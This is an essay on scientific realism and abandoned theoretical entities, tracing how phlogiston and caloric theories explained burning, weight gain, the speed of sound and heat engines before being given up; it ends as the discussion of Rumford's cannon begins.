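# The luminiferous ether and other well-supported theoretical entities that turned out not to exist

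## Inferring things that cannot be observed

Scientists often explain what they can see by supposing that something they cannot see exists. Atoms, genes and electrons entered science this way, and scientists still believe in them. Other suppositions were just as respectable in their day but were later abandoned, and philosophers of science discuss three of these more than most. From the early eighteenth century until about 1790, most chemists believed that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn. Between the 1780s and about 1850, most chemists and physicists identified heat with a weightless fluid called caloric. From the 1820s until the years after 1905, most physicists held that light is a wave in the luminiferous (light-carrying) ether, a medium filling all space, as a ripple is a wave in water. These dates are rough because opinion shifted over decades. The firmest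 is 1905, when Einstein declared the ether superfluous (Torretti 2007, *Getting rid of the Ether*).

The people who believed in these substances were among the best scientists of their time. Their theories explained much, and they reasoned much as physicists later did about electrons. This raises the question of how far a theory's success justifies belief in the unseen things it describes. The dispute over that question begins with a kind of inference that everybody uses.

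### Inference to the best explanation

The best-known everyday example of this inference comes from Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who distrusts it when scientists apply it to unobservable things. Lyons retells the example in *Scientific Realism* (2025). Van Fraassen hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet at midnight, his cheese disappears, and he infers that a mouse has come to live with him. The evidence doesn't guarantee a mouse, since a branch tapping on the wall and a flatmate who likes cheese would leave much the same signs. But he believes in the mouse because it explains the evidence better than anything else he can think of.

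Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook rule: given evidence E and candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, infer that the candidate that best explains E is true. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so a new fact can overturn it even if all the old facts remain true.

The English physicist J. J. Thomson reasoned in this way about cathode rays, the beams that cross a nearly airless glass tube under high voltage. The rays carried negative charge, and electric and magnetic forces deflected them just as they would deflect negatively charged bodies moving along the same path. Thomson wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion" that the rays were charged particles of matter. Some unknown cause might have produced the same effects, but he had no other good explanation. We now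 call his particles electrons.

The rule is less reliable than these examples suggest. Philosophers usually judge which explanation is "best" by its simplicity, its generality and its fit with established theories, but they have no agreed way of weighing these against one another. It is also not obvious that being simple makes a hypothesis more likely to be true. A worse problem is that scientists can compare only the explanations that somebody has thought of. If the true one is not among them, they will choose what van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". John Stuart Mill had already raised this worry about the ether, in a passage that Lyons quotes. He warned that a hypothesis may account for all the known phenomena, but so may a thousand others that our experience does not equip us to imagine.

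### Posits, reference and success

A theoretical entity, or posit, is something that scientists do not directly observe but whose existence they assert to explain what they do observe. "Observe" here has the narrow sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, which counts a thing as observable if a person could perceive it with unaided senses under favourable conditions. Planets and platypuses are therefore observable, but proteins and protons are not, however good the instruments. Reference is the relation between a term and the thing it names. "Electron" refers if electrons exist and fails to refer if they do not.

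The empirical success of a theory is its record of correct predictions, explanations and practical applications. Philosophers give special weight to novel predictions, which are correct predictions of something that nobody used in building the theory. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory of gravitation. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, working independently, kept Newton's theory and supposed that an eighth planet was disturbing Uranus. Their hypothesis accounted for the straying, but they had designed it to do that. The new planet's location was a novel prediction, which observers confirmed in 1846 when they found Neptune in the part of the sky that Le Verrier had calculated. Lyons distinguishes a stricter standard, temporal novelty, which requires that the phenomenon was unknown when the scientist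 made the prediction. Neptune meets both standards, but many other cases meet only the looser one.

Approximate truth is harder to define. Few philosophers think that even the best current theories are exactly right, so they argue over whether those theories are close to the truth, and "close" needs a meaning. Karl Popper proposed to rank theories by comparing their true and false consequences. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý proved that on his definition a theory can be closer to the truth than a rival only if it is true outright, which is useless for comparing two false theories. Later formal definitions have had their own critics, and many philosophers make do with examples, of which the commonest is the limiting case. In Newton's mechanics a body of mass $m$ and speed $v$ has momentum $mv$. In Einstein's it has

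$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. When $v$ is small beside $c$ the square root is almost 1 and the formulas nearly agree; for an airliner flying at 250 metres a second they differ by about one part in three trillion. Newton's formula is approximately true in a perfectly good sense. It is less clear what the phrase could mean for a claim of existence. A number can be nearly right, but it sounds odd to say that a substance nearly exists.

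### Scientific realism and the no-miracles argument

Scientific realism is the view that successful mature theories are approximately true and that the entities they posit mostly exist. A mature theory is, roughly, one that belongs to a well-established field or has survived serious testing. Musgrave's shorter version, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, is that science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it. Realists mean this literally, and hold that electrons exist and would exist even if no physicist had ever thought of them.

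The no-miracles argument dominates the discussion. It comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, noted that physicists and biologists make correct predictions with theories of electrons, curved space-time and DNA molecules. He argued that this success is unsurprising if these things exist and the theories are at least partly right about how they behave, but has no explanation if none of them exists.

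Putnam also drew on an unpublished essay by Richard Boyd, who reduced realism to two principles: terms in a mature science typically refer, and the laws of its theories are typically approximately true. Boyd noticed that when scientists replace a theory, they try to keep its laws as limiting cases of the new ones. This is often harder than just keeping the old theory's correct predictions and adding new ones, which would be enough to improve on it. Boyd explained this by saying that scientists believe the old laws are approximately true, and that the strategy works because this belief is correct.

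The no-miracles argument is itself an inference to the best explanation, applied to the success of scientific theories. Putnam explained the success of electron theory by supposing that it is roughly true, just as Thomson explained the behaviour of cathode rays by supposing that there are electrons. Anyone who doubts that explanatory merit is a sign of truth in Thomson's case has the same reason to doubt it in Putnam's.

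Van Fraassen offered a different explanation of success. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the theories still in use are successful ones, just as the species still alive are the ones that survived. This explains their success without assuming a miracle or that the theories are true. Musgrave replied that it explains why scientists have successful theories but not why a particular theory succeeds. He added that it doesn't explain novel predictions, because there is no evident reason why a theory that scientists kept for fitting known facts should also fit facts of a kind nobody had yet considered. That reply is a good one, and it is the main reason realists now rely so much on novel prediction.

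Lyons also objects that a theory with a true core may still fail, because nobody can derive a prediction from the core alone. To predict a planet's path across the sky from Newton's laws, an astronomer has to add assumptions about masses, distances and the number of planets, and any of these may be wrong. The same law of gravitation gave an inaccurate orbit for Uranus when astronomers assumed seven planets and an accurate one when they assumed eight. A realist can answer that the added assumptions must be roughly right too. Lyons responds that scientists have drawn striking novel predictions from theories that were wrong at the core, and his examples include phlogiston and caloric. Whether that response succeeds depends on the details of the cases.

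### The anti-realist alternative

Anti-realists hold that success justifies less than this. The logical positivists, a movement of the early twentieth century, tried to tie the meaning of theoretical terms to observation, so that "electron" might mean something like a white streak in a cloud chamber, the vapour-filled box in which physicists photographed particle tracks. Philosophers later abandoned this account of meaning, and van Fraassen's constructive empiricism does not rely on it. He reads theories as literally as realists do, but he thinks that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, which means that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. One may believe that much of a good theory and remain agnostic about the rest, so van Fraassen sees no need to affirm or deny that electrons exist.

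Someone who doubts unobservable entities can also believe in the mouse. A mouse is observable, so believing in it is almost the same as believing that all observable events will be as if there were a mouse. The example therefore cannot show that people who reason this way are committed to believing in things that nobody could ever see.

Van Fraassen also argues against the demand for explanation. The realist finds a regularity among observable events and, unwilling to call it a coincidence, explains it by something deeper. But that deeper level has regularities of its own, which by the same reasoning need a still deeper explanation, and so on. If the realist may stop somewhere, van Fraassen suggests, they may as well stop at what people can observe. This seems too quick, because an explanation can be worth having even if it leaves something else unexplained.

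Agnosticism about unobservable entities is also less safe than it sounds. Anyone who calls a theory empirically adequate accepts everything it implies about observable things, including those nobody has yet observed. Chemists turned against phlogiston partly because of weights they measured on a balance, so an eighteenth-century empiricist who accepted only the theory's claims about observable things would also have been wrong.

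### Three ways for a posit to fail

The claim that phlogiston exists implies almost nothing about fires by itself. Lyons points out that, in general, saying a thing exists explains very little until scientists attach properties to it, so they always do. They can therefore be wrong about the thing's properties as well as about its existence.

Sometimes nothing remotely like the proposed entity exists. Ancient and medieval astronomers thought that crystalline spheres carried the moon, the sun and the stars around the earth, but nothing in the sky corresponds to those spheres.

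In other cases the proposed entity does not exist, but something else plays part of the role scientists gave it. The ether may be an example. Nineteenth-century physicists wanted a medium that fills the space between bodies and carries electric and magnetic action across it. According to a review of William Berkson's *Fields of Force* (1975), this medium came to be called the field after Einstein profoundly reinterpreted the concept.

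Sometimes the thing exists, but scientists described it badly. Putnam's example is the electron in the early atomic theory of Niels Bohr and Ernest Rutherford. Nothing exactly fits their description, since the electrons of later quantum mechanics have very strange properties that theirs did not. But there are particles with the right charge and mass, and their flow is the electric current in a wire, as Bohr and Rutherford thought. Putnam concludes that Bohr was talking about these particles and was partly mistaken about them. He bases this conclusion on what he calls the principle of benefit of the doubt. Under this principle, if a speaker's description fits nothing exactly, but it is clear how to correct it so that it fits something, we should assume that the speaker would have accepted the correction.

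How these failures are classified depends on how a word gets its reference. Putnam reads the philosopher Paul Feyerabend as treating a scientist's theoretical description as, in effect, a definition. On that view, even Bohr's "electron" referred to nothing. On the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Putnam developed, a term instead names whatever causes the phenomena that led scientists to introduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* points out that this makes it almost impossible for a term to fail to refer. Burning has some cause, so "phlogiston" would refer to that. Putnam did not go nearly that far. He held that Mendel's "gene" and Dalton's "atom" referred, but that "ether" and "phlogiston" did not. He also saw that if later science always judged earlier terms to name nothing, people would have reason to expect the same of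 today's terms, an argument now known as the pessimistic meta-induction.

Philosophers still disagree about which kind of failure fits each of the three substances. Putnam denied that "phlogiston" refers to anything, but Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston theory described the causal structure of the world correctly to some extent, and that we can regard some of its central terms as referring. Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, rejects the claim that enough of caloric theory survived to support scientific realism, while Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find substantial continuity of structure between caloric theory and the modern theory of heat as molecular motion. Part of the disagreement about the ether is over how much of a medium one can take away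 before what remains should be called something else.

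## Phlogiston and the chemistry of burning

Seventeenth-century chemists often explained a body's properties by a few "principles" they supposed it contained. The German chemist Johann Joachim Becher proposed four principles, water and three kinds of earth, and held that one of the earths made things burn. Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) adopted Becher's scheme and named the inflammable earth phlogiston, from the Greek word for combustible. Stahl held that a body burns by giving off phlogiston, and that charcoal burns well because it is full of phlogiston, while ash doesn't burn because it has none left.

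Stahl did not think anyone could collect phlogiston on its own, so he tried to show it moving from one body to another. Oil of vitriol (sulphuric acid) doesn't burn, but when he combined it with powdered charcoal he got sulphur, which burns more readily than charcoal. He concluded that the charcoal had supplied the missing phlogiston. Similarly, when he stirred a little oil, pitch or tallow into melted tin, the skin of ash that had formed on it became tin again. Joseph Priestley, in *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783), called it Stahl's great discovery that the same principle could pass between things as different as sulphur, wood and metals.

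This was a respectable inference to the best explanation, but the experiments showed only that charcoal turns the acid into sulphur. They didn't show whether the charcoal added something to the acid or removed something from it. Chemists now think it removed oxygen. It was hard for Stahl to consider this, because he believed that air never combines with other substances.

### What phlogiston explained

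Most metals, if heated for long enough in air, turn into a dull powder. Eighteenth-century chemists called the powder a calx and the process calcination, and they thought of rusting in the same way. For Stahl calcination was a kind of burning:

$$\text{metal} \rightarrow \text{calx} + \text{phlogiston}$$

A modern chemist writes instead:

$$\text{metal} + \text{oxygen} \rightarrow \text{oxide}$$

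The powder that Stahl's followers called a calx is now called an oxide. Modern chemists describe a gain of oxygen wherever Stahl's followers described a loss of phlogiston, so the two accounts agree about which processes are alike and which are the reverse of each other.

Smelting reverses calcination. Many ores are calxes, and heating one with charcoal produces metal. In Stahl's theory, the charcoal gives its phlogiston to the ore, which explains why heat alone is usually not enough. Chemists also thought phlogiston made metals malleable, which would explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do.

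The theory covered breathing as well as burning. A candle under a glass jar goes out while there is still plenty of wax. Stahl thought this happened because air can hold only so much phlogiston, and burning stops when the air is full. Later chemists believed that animals breathe out phlogiston and suffocate when the air can take no more. Something then had to remove phlogiston from the atmosphere, and Stahl thought that plants did. According to Ball (*Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea*), the Scottish geologist James Hutton thought that plants took up phlogiston as a kind of fixed sunlight, and that some of it ended up underground as coal.

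Chemists used phlogiston in the laboratory as well as in such speculations. Kim (2008), in *The ‘Instrumental’ Reality of Phlogiston*, argues that for French chemists it was as real as any other substance. They obtained it through practical operations, and it had its own place in the affinity table, their chart of which substances combine most readily with which.

In August 1774 Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that was easy to breathe and, by his test of air quality, four or five times better than common air. Air with less phlogiston should be able to absorb more of it from a flame, so he named the gas dephlogisticated air. We call it oxygen, though philosophers dispute whether his name already referred to it. The theory explained the gas only after he had found it. Priestley admitted that he might naturally have imagined such an air but had no idea it was possible.

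### Priestley's reduction of lead

By the early 1780s some chemists thought they could collect phlogiston. Henry Cavendish had dissolved metals in dilute acids in 1766 and obtained "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, which he took to be phlogiston escaping from the metal. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan also identified inflammable air with phlogiston. Priestley was less sure, and had been much inclined to adopt the rival view of the French chemist Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier, that metals contain no phlogiston and gain something from the air when they turn to calx.

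Priestley put some minium, a red calx of lead, on a piece of broken crucible inside a glass receiver filled with inflammable air and standing over water. He heated the minium by focusing sunlight on it with a twelve-inch lens. The powder turned black and then became liquid lead, while the water rose to replace the gas. In his most careful trial, 101 ounce measures of gas (about three litres) shrank to two ounce measures. He concluded that the inflammable air was pure phlogiston, because all of it had gone into the lead. The same treatment produced no metal in common air, fixed air (carbon dioxide) or dephlogisticated air.

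He also tried to measure how much phlogiston each metal contains, and found that an ounce of tin took up 377 ounce measures of gas. By a modern calculation, turning tin dioxide into an ounce of tin should use about 400. His figure was close, but the gas was hydrogen, which removes oxygen from the calx and does not stay in the tin.

In 1976 Musgrave, whose reply to van Fraassen relied on novel prediction, presented the lead experiment as a triumphant prediction of the phlogiston theory. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010), reports Musgrave's view and does not dispute that part of it. Priestley's own account complicates the case. If phlogiston turns calxes into metals, and inflammable air contains phlogiston, then minium heated in inflammable air should become lead. Nobody had used that result to build the theory, so the appearance of lead meets the looser standard of novelty.

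This case is weaker by the stricter standard because Priestley already had a hint. Inflammable air had blackened red-hot glass tubes and largely vanished, and he had explained this by saying that the lead calx in the glass drew phlogiston out of the gas. He also didn't predict that all the gas would disappear. He wrote that he had "no fixed opinion on the subject" and thought it more probable that some other kind of air would remain. So the theory yielded one correct novel prediction, that lead would appear. The complete disappearance of the gas surprised Priestley, who then interpreted it as further evidence for phlogiston.

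Accurate weighing would have exposed Priestley's mistake. By modern figures, making 100 grams of lead from minium uses up about 1.3 grams of hydrogen. The solid loses about 10 grams of oxygen, which combines with the hydrogen to form water. If the hydrogen went into the lead, as he believed, the solid would gain 1.3 grams instead. Priestley often tried to show a gain in weight, but the heat drove off some of the calx as vapour, so he couldn't get a reliable figure. He was sure a better experiment would show a gain. Because he had confined the gas over water, he couldn't notice that more water had formed.

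### The weight of the calx

Weight was already the theory's oldest difficulty. If 100 grams of mercury turn entirely into red calx, the calx weighs about 108 grams. Suppose that the mercury has only lost phlogiston, and that the phlogiston weighed $p$ grams. Then

$$100 - p = 108, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = -8.$$

Chemists had long known that some metals gain weight in this way. In 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals generally do.

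One of Stahl's explanations was that a calx is heavier than its metal because it is denser. This was a blunder even at the time, since packing the same matter more tightly doesn't change its weight, and Robert Boyle had already known that calxes are less dense than their metals.

Other chemists accepted that phlogiston has negative weight. In 1764 the chemist Chardenon proposed that it is inherently light and makes the bodies that contain it weigh less. Priestley recalled that this idea had had "great patrons", though Chang says that only a small number of chemists ever held it. It revived an old belief that fire naturally tends upwards, so it wasn't invented just to save the theory, but one critic told Chardenon that every believer in universal gravitation would oppose him. Charcoal is also a problem for the idea. If losing phlogiston makes a body heavier, the ash of burnt charcoal ought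 to outweigh the charcoal, but it weighs almost nothing.

A much better answer was that something else enters the metal as the phlogiston leaves. If the mercury gives up $p$ grams of phlogiston and takes in $8 + p$ grams of something from the air, it gains 8 grams whatever the value of $p$. This was reasonable, and so was identifying phlogiston with hydrogen, which gave chemists a gas they could collect and weigh in place of a principle that nobody could isolate. But they now had to say what entered the metal, and Kirwan said that it became fixed air. Other chemists tested this by heating calxes and found that fixed air came out only if the calx contained carbon impurities.

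### Lavoisier's case

Lavoisier began work on the weight problem in 1772, after hearing of Guyton's results. He burned phosphorus and sulphur with a burning glass under an inverted vessel over water. The solids gained weight and the volume of air shrank. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, describes three sealed notes that Lavoisier then deposited with the French Academy. In the first he claimed that burning phosphorus absorbs air, and in the second he added that it releases phlogiston at the same time. In the third he suggested that he could explain the whole process without phlogiston.

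Lavoisier turned next to metals in closed vessels, and reported in 1774 that the weight they gained was roughly the weight of the air they absorbed. The red calx of mercury was the strongest evidence, because it turns back into mercury when heated by itself, without charcoal to supply phlogiston. If 108 grams of calx give 100 grams of mercury and 8 grams of oxygen, the two products account for all the weight of the calx. Priestley didn't accept this result. He held that a careful experimenter would always find some fixed air as well, but Lavoisier attributed the fixed air to dirty equipment or impure materials.

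Lavoisier had more trouble with inflammable air. He believed that oxygen makes acids, so he expected burning inflammable air in oxygen to produce one. He tried it in 1777 and again in 1781–82, found no acid, and missed the water that had formed. Meanwhile, he could not explain Priestley's lead. During these years he avoided an open quarrel over phlogiston, according to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, and changed his tone only when he heard news about the composition of water in 1783.

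Lavoisier learned that Cavendish had exploded inflammable air with dephlogisticated air and obtained water, and he concluded that water is a compound of the two gases. On this account, the calx in Priestley's receiver had given up oxygen, which had combined with the inflammable air. Priestley repeated his experiment over mercury, where he could see any water that formed, and water appeared. In 1785 Lavoisier passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel containing iron. The iron took up the oxygen, and hydrogen came out at the far end. He announced that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 of a pound of oxygen. The modern figure is about 0.89, so his eight decimal places were unjustified. In the same year he declared Stahl's phlogiston "imaginary".

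Cavendish explained the same experiments differently. He thought that water is an element, that inflammable air is water with added phlogiston, and that dephlogisticated air is water deprived of it, so combining the two airs gives ordinary water. In his theory, a calx is a metal that has lost phlogiston and gained water. If phlogiston weighs the same as hydrogen, 100 grams of mercury lose 1 gram and gain 9, which makes 108. Weighing the calx therefore cannot refute the theory. The gun barrel experiment doesn't refute it either, because the hot iron may have given its phlogiston to the steam. Cavendish wrote in 1784 that phlogiston "explains all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" principles, and he had a fair case at the time.

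Lavoisier also made serious mistakes. He named oxygen "acid-former" because he believed that every acid contains it. Muriatic acid (our hydrochloric acid) contains only hydrogen and chlorine, but he was so sure it contained oxygen that he listed the "muriatic radical", which he expected to remain after the oxygen was removed, as an element. He thought that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas as it condenses, but gunpowder burns without any gas around it. He also thought that heat was a substance, which he called caloric. Boantza and Gal quote James St John, a supporter of the new chemistry, who wrote in 1788 that the matter of heat was still phlogiston, whatever one called it.

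### Whether chemists gave up phlogiston too early

Chang thinks historians have judged the contest by listing only phlogiston's failures. By his count, Lavoisier's theory had about as many, and there is no agreed way to add them up. He doesn't think Lavoisier was ahead on novel predictions either. Lavoisier adopted his account of water to explain a result he hadn't expected, and his later successes with iron and steam also followed from Cavendish's theory. Chang also lists about two dozen chemists who kept defending phlogiston, tried to stay neutral, or opposed Lavoisier on other grounds. In a later book, which Kusch discusses, he concludes that chemists should have kept both systems. He suggests that keeping phlogiston could have sped up the study of chemical energy and perhaps led physicists to electrons sooner.

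Kusch replies that a list of dissenters means little without totals. The historian Carleton Perrin counted 45 authors in France who had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, 24 more who declared their support in the 1790s, and 6 who kept resisting. Three of the men on Chang's list had died by 1786. Kusch also denies that there was a single phlogiston system to preserve. The phlogiston that might have suggested electrons was a weightless fluid, but Kirwan had identified his with a weighable gas.

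Blumenthal and Ladyman make the most thorough comparison in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766-1791* (2018). They take the phlogiston theories one at a time, which avoids Chang's objection that disagreement among phlogiston chemists doesn't show that any particular one of them was wrong. They grant that by 1791 Lavoisier's claims about acids and combustion had run into counterexamples, but they find the evidence overwhelmingly on his side by 1790–91, with 1785 as the turning point. The rival theories conflicted with experiment or contradicted themselves, or their proponents had not found a way to test them. Cavendish had privately given up phlogiston by January 1787, and Kirwan gave it up in 1791, saying that he knew of no decisive experiment in which phlogiston and dephlogisticated air formed fixed air.

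In Germany the argument centered on the red calx of mercury. Several chemists there claimed in 1790 and 1791 that freshly made calx gives off no oxygen, and that Lavoisier's samples must have absorbed water from the atmosphere. Sigismund Friedrich Hermbstädt repeated the experiment in Berlin in 1793 before more than a dozen witnesses, using some calx that his opponents had sent him. Each time he collected oxygen equal in weight to what the calx had lost. Most of the leading German defenders of phlogiston conceded within months.

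Kusch also argues that even if the experiments left the question open, chemists had good reason to follow the side whose results they had learned to trust. Klein (2014) adds that Lavoisier's system made chemistry easier to teach and communicate. That helps explain why the system spread, but it isn't evidence that calxes contain oxygen. Hermbstädt's weighings are evidence of this, and a chemist could accept them while rejecting everything Lavoisier had said about acids. The choice to side with Lavoisier on this central question looks justified by about 1790, whatever one thinks of the rest of his system.

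Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that it was rational to drop phlogiston and doubts most of the benefits that Chang expects from keeping it. But he thinks keeping it would also have been rational, because so many chemists had identified it with hydrogen. They could have gone on calling that gas phlogiston, though they would still have had to give up Stahl's belief that metals contain it.

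## Caloric, or heat as a substance

The chemistry that replaced phlogiston had its own weightless substance, caloric, which Lavoisier listed among the elements in 1789, beside oxygen and hydrogen. *Resisting the pessimistic induction* (Psillos 1999) describes it as an indestructible fluid of fine particles that warms any body that absorbs it. Its particles supposedly repelled one another, while ordinary matter attracted them. Hermbstädt had used a balance to refute the German defenders of phlogiston, but nobody could refute caloric that way because it weighed nothing. But one claim of the theory, that no process creates or destroys caloric, turned out to be testable.

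### What caloric explained

According to the caloric theory, an iron bar gets longer when heated because caloric, a fluid that repels itself, enters the gaps between the iron particles and pushes them apart. Gases were thought to expand the most because they contained the most caloric. The theory had trouble with water, which shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C. Conduction was easier to explain. If one end of a poker is in the fire, caloric builds up there, and its own repulsion drives it towards the other end.

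The theory also explained what the Scottish chemist Joseph Black, who discovered it around 1760, called latent, or hidden, heat. Melting ice stays at 0 °C as it absorbs heat, and boiling water stays at 100 °C. Heating a kilogram of water from freezing to boiling takes 100 kilocalories (a kilocalorie warms a kilogram of water by one degree), and boiling it all away takes about 540 more. Lavoisier distinguished free caloric, which affects a thermometer, from caloric that has combined with matter, much as oxygen combines with a metal. In this theory, the combined caloric becomes free again when steam condenses, so the same 540 kilocalories come out.

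In 1783 Lavoisier and Laplace described an instrument that used the latent heat of ice to measure the heat a body gave off. They put a hot body in a wire basket, packed ice around it, and added a second layer of ice outside the first to keep out the warmth of the room. When the body had cooled to 0 °C, they weighed the water that had drained from the inner ice. By modern figures, a kilogram of iron at 100 °C would melt about 135 grams. They also shut a guinea pig in the instrument, and its body heat melted about 13 ounces of ice in ten hours.

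The method assumes that all the heat leaving the body goes into the ice. This follows if heat is an indestructible fluid, but it is also true in modern physics, because nothing in the calorimeter does any appreciable mechanical work. The rival theory, that heat is a motion of the particles of matter, was already familiar, but Lavoisier and Laplace did not need to choose between the two. *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn, 1964) notes that they said the nature of heat mattered little for measuring specific heats. Calorimetry therefore gave the fluid theory less support than its tidy results might suggest.

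### The speed of sound

Caloric theorists had a more impressive success with a problem that Newton had left unsolved. In a sound wave the air is alternately denser and thinner than usual. The wave travels faster if air resists squeezing more strongly, and slower if the air is denser. If $p$ is the pressure and $\rho$ the density, the speed is

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{dp}{d\rho}}$$

where $dp/d\rho$ is the rise in pressure for each small rise in density. Newton assumed, in effect, that the air stays at the same temperature. Boyle's law then applies, so a 1 per cent rise in density brings a 1 per cent rise in pressure, and $dp/d\rho$ is simply $p/\rho$. At 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, $p$ is 101,300 pascals and $\rho$ is 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives

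$$u = \sqrt{\frac{101{,}300}{1.293}} \approx 280 \text{ metres a second.}$$

The measured speed of sound in air is about 331 metres a second. Newton knew that his calculated speed was too low, and he tried to correct it by supposing that the particles of air are a tenth as wide as the distance between them and that sound crosses them instantly. This raised his figure from 979 to 1,088 feet a second, and he thought water vapour might account for the rest. Nobody found this convincing for long, and in 1759 the mathematician Leonhard Euler admitted that the cause of the discrepancy was still unknown.

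By 1802, Laplace had found why Newton's calculated speed of sound was too low. His explanation in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816) starts with air that is heated at constant pressure and expands. Only part of the caloric it absorbs raises its temperature, and the rest becomes latent as the air expands. If the air is then compressed to its original volume, the latent caloric reappears and warms it. A sound wave compresses air too quickly for this heat to escape, so the air pushes back harder than Newton had assumed.

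The size of the effect depends on two specific heats. Let $c_p$ be the heat that warms a given amount of air by one degree at constant pressure, and $c_v$ the heat that does so when the air cannot expand. The first is larger, because it includes the part that Laplace thought became latent. He showed that Newton's speed has to be multiplied by the square root of $c_p/c_v$. For air this ratio is about 1.4, so

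$$u = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_v}\cdot\frac{p}{\rho}} \approx 280 \times \sqrt{1.4} \approx 331 \text{ metres a second.}$$

Squeezing air by 1 per cent also warms it by about one degree, so its pressure rises by about 1.4 per cent.

Laplace did not have the figure of 1.4. The specific heat of a gas was so hard to measure that two attempts in the 1780s differed by a factor of five. In 1816 he relied on François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard, who had compared equal volumes of air at two pressures. When the pressure was 36 per cent higher, the air gave off 24 per cent more heat as it cooled. Laplace divided 36 by 24 to get a ratio of 1.5, and calculated a speed of about 345 metres a second. Members of the French Academy had measured 337. He thought this was close enough to prove his explanation beyond dispute.

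Finn points out that Delaroche and Bérard's measurement was wrong and that they should have found 36 per cent more heat. With the correct figure, Laplace's method would have given a ratio of 1 and no correction. In 1821 and again in 1822, Laplace changed his theory of how caloric acts, and both times he fitted the new version to the same faulty data.

A direct measurement of the ratio of air's two specific heats brought Laplace's calculated speed of sound close to the measured one. Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes had pumped a little air out of a glass vessel and then opened a valve for a moment. Air rushed in, compressing and warming the air inside. After they closed the valve, the vessel cooled and the pressure fell, which showed how much the air had warmed. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and J. J. Welter apparently did much the same in 1822 and obtained a ratio of 1.3748. Laplace used this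 ratio in 1823 to calculate a speed of 337.7 metres a second, compared with a new measurement of 340.9.

This result meets the looser standard of novelty. Laplace had proposed the warming to explain why sound is faster than Newton calculated, but nobody had used the speed of sound to arrive at 1.3748, so the size of the correction was a real test. But it hardly tested the caloric fluid, because the 1823 calculation uses only the measured warming and the assumption that the heat has no time to escape. Finn calls the calculation essentially independent of any theory of heat. Psillos thinks the same is true of the caloric theory's successes in general, but Chang disagrees.

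A close match with the measured speed of sound was not decisive by itself. In 1830 John Herapath, who thought that heat was motion, simply put a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ under the square root in Newton's formula at the start of a long derivation. His result was closer to the measured speed than Laplace's, and he considered Laplace's hypothesis defeated.

### Carnot's heat engine

In *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from heat, and whether some other substance would serve better than steam. He began from the caloric theory, on which the furnace supplies caloric to the boiler, the steam carries it through the cylinder, and the cold water of the condenser takes it away. Carnot held that the engine uses up no caloric, as a water wheel uses up no water. The power of a waterfall depends on the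 amount of water and how far it falls, and he reasoned that the power of an engine likewise depends on the amount of caloric and the difference in temperature between boiler and condenser.

When heat passes directly from something hot to something cold, it falls without doing any work. Carnot therefore imagined an engine in which this never happens. It consists of a cylinder of air with a piston, and it goes through four steps:

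1. The air touches a hot body and expands, taking in heat while its temperature stays the same.
2. The air continues to expand with nothing to heat it, and cools to the temperature of a cold body.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it, and it gives up heat at that lower temperature.
4. The piston compresses the air further with nothing to cool it, until it is as hot as it was at the start.

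The hot air pushes the piston out with more force than it takes to push the piston back against the cooler air, so each cycle yields some work. The engine can also run backwards, consuming the same amount of work to move the caloric from the cold body to the hot one.

Carnot argued that no engine can do better than this one. If a better engine existed, it could drive his engine backwards, return all the caloric to the hot body, and still have some work left over. Repeating this would produce unlimited work from nothing, which Carnot considered impossible. The most work anyone can get from a given quantity of heat therefore depends only on the two temperatures. Engineers who hoped for more power from alcohol vapour were mistaken. They would do better to widen the temperature difference, since a good steam engine worked between about 160 and 40 °C, while burning coal could supply well over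 1,000 °C.

Carnot tested the principle with published data. He calculated that 1,000 kilocalories falling from 1 °C to 0 °C would yield 1.395 units of work with air and 1.290 with steam, where one unit is the work needed to lift a cubic metre of water one metre. He thought errors in the data could explain the difference. Modern thermodynamics gives about 1.56 for both.

Carnot also concluded that heat falling by one degree yields more work at low temperatures than at high ones. This is true, but his argument relied on experiments by Delaroche and Bérard that seemed to show that thinner air has a greater capacity for heat. He noted that if this capacity did not vary with density, the difference in work would disappear. The capacity in fact hardly varies, so with accurate data his argument would have led him to a false conclusion.

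The theory later passed a stricter test by predicting an effect that nobody had yet observed. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson applied Carnot's reasoning to freezing water, still assuming that heat is conserved. He predicted that each extra atmosphere of pressure would lower the freezing point by about 0.0075 °C. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, soon measured the effect and found close agreement.

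### Rumford's cannon

The case against an indestructible fluid was by then half a century old. Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, had supervised the boring of brass cannon at the Munich arsenal and noticed that the gun became hot and the metal chips were hotter than boiling water. In *An Inquiry concerning the Source of the Heat* (1798), he asked where this heat came from.

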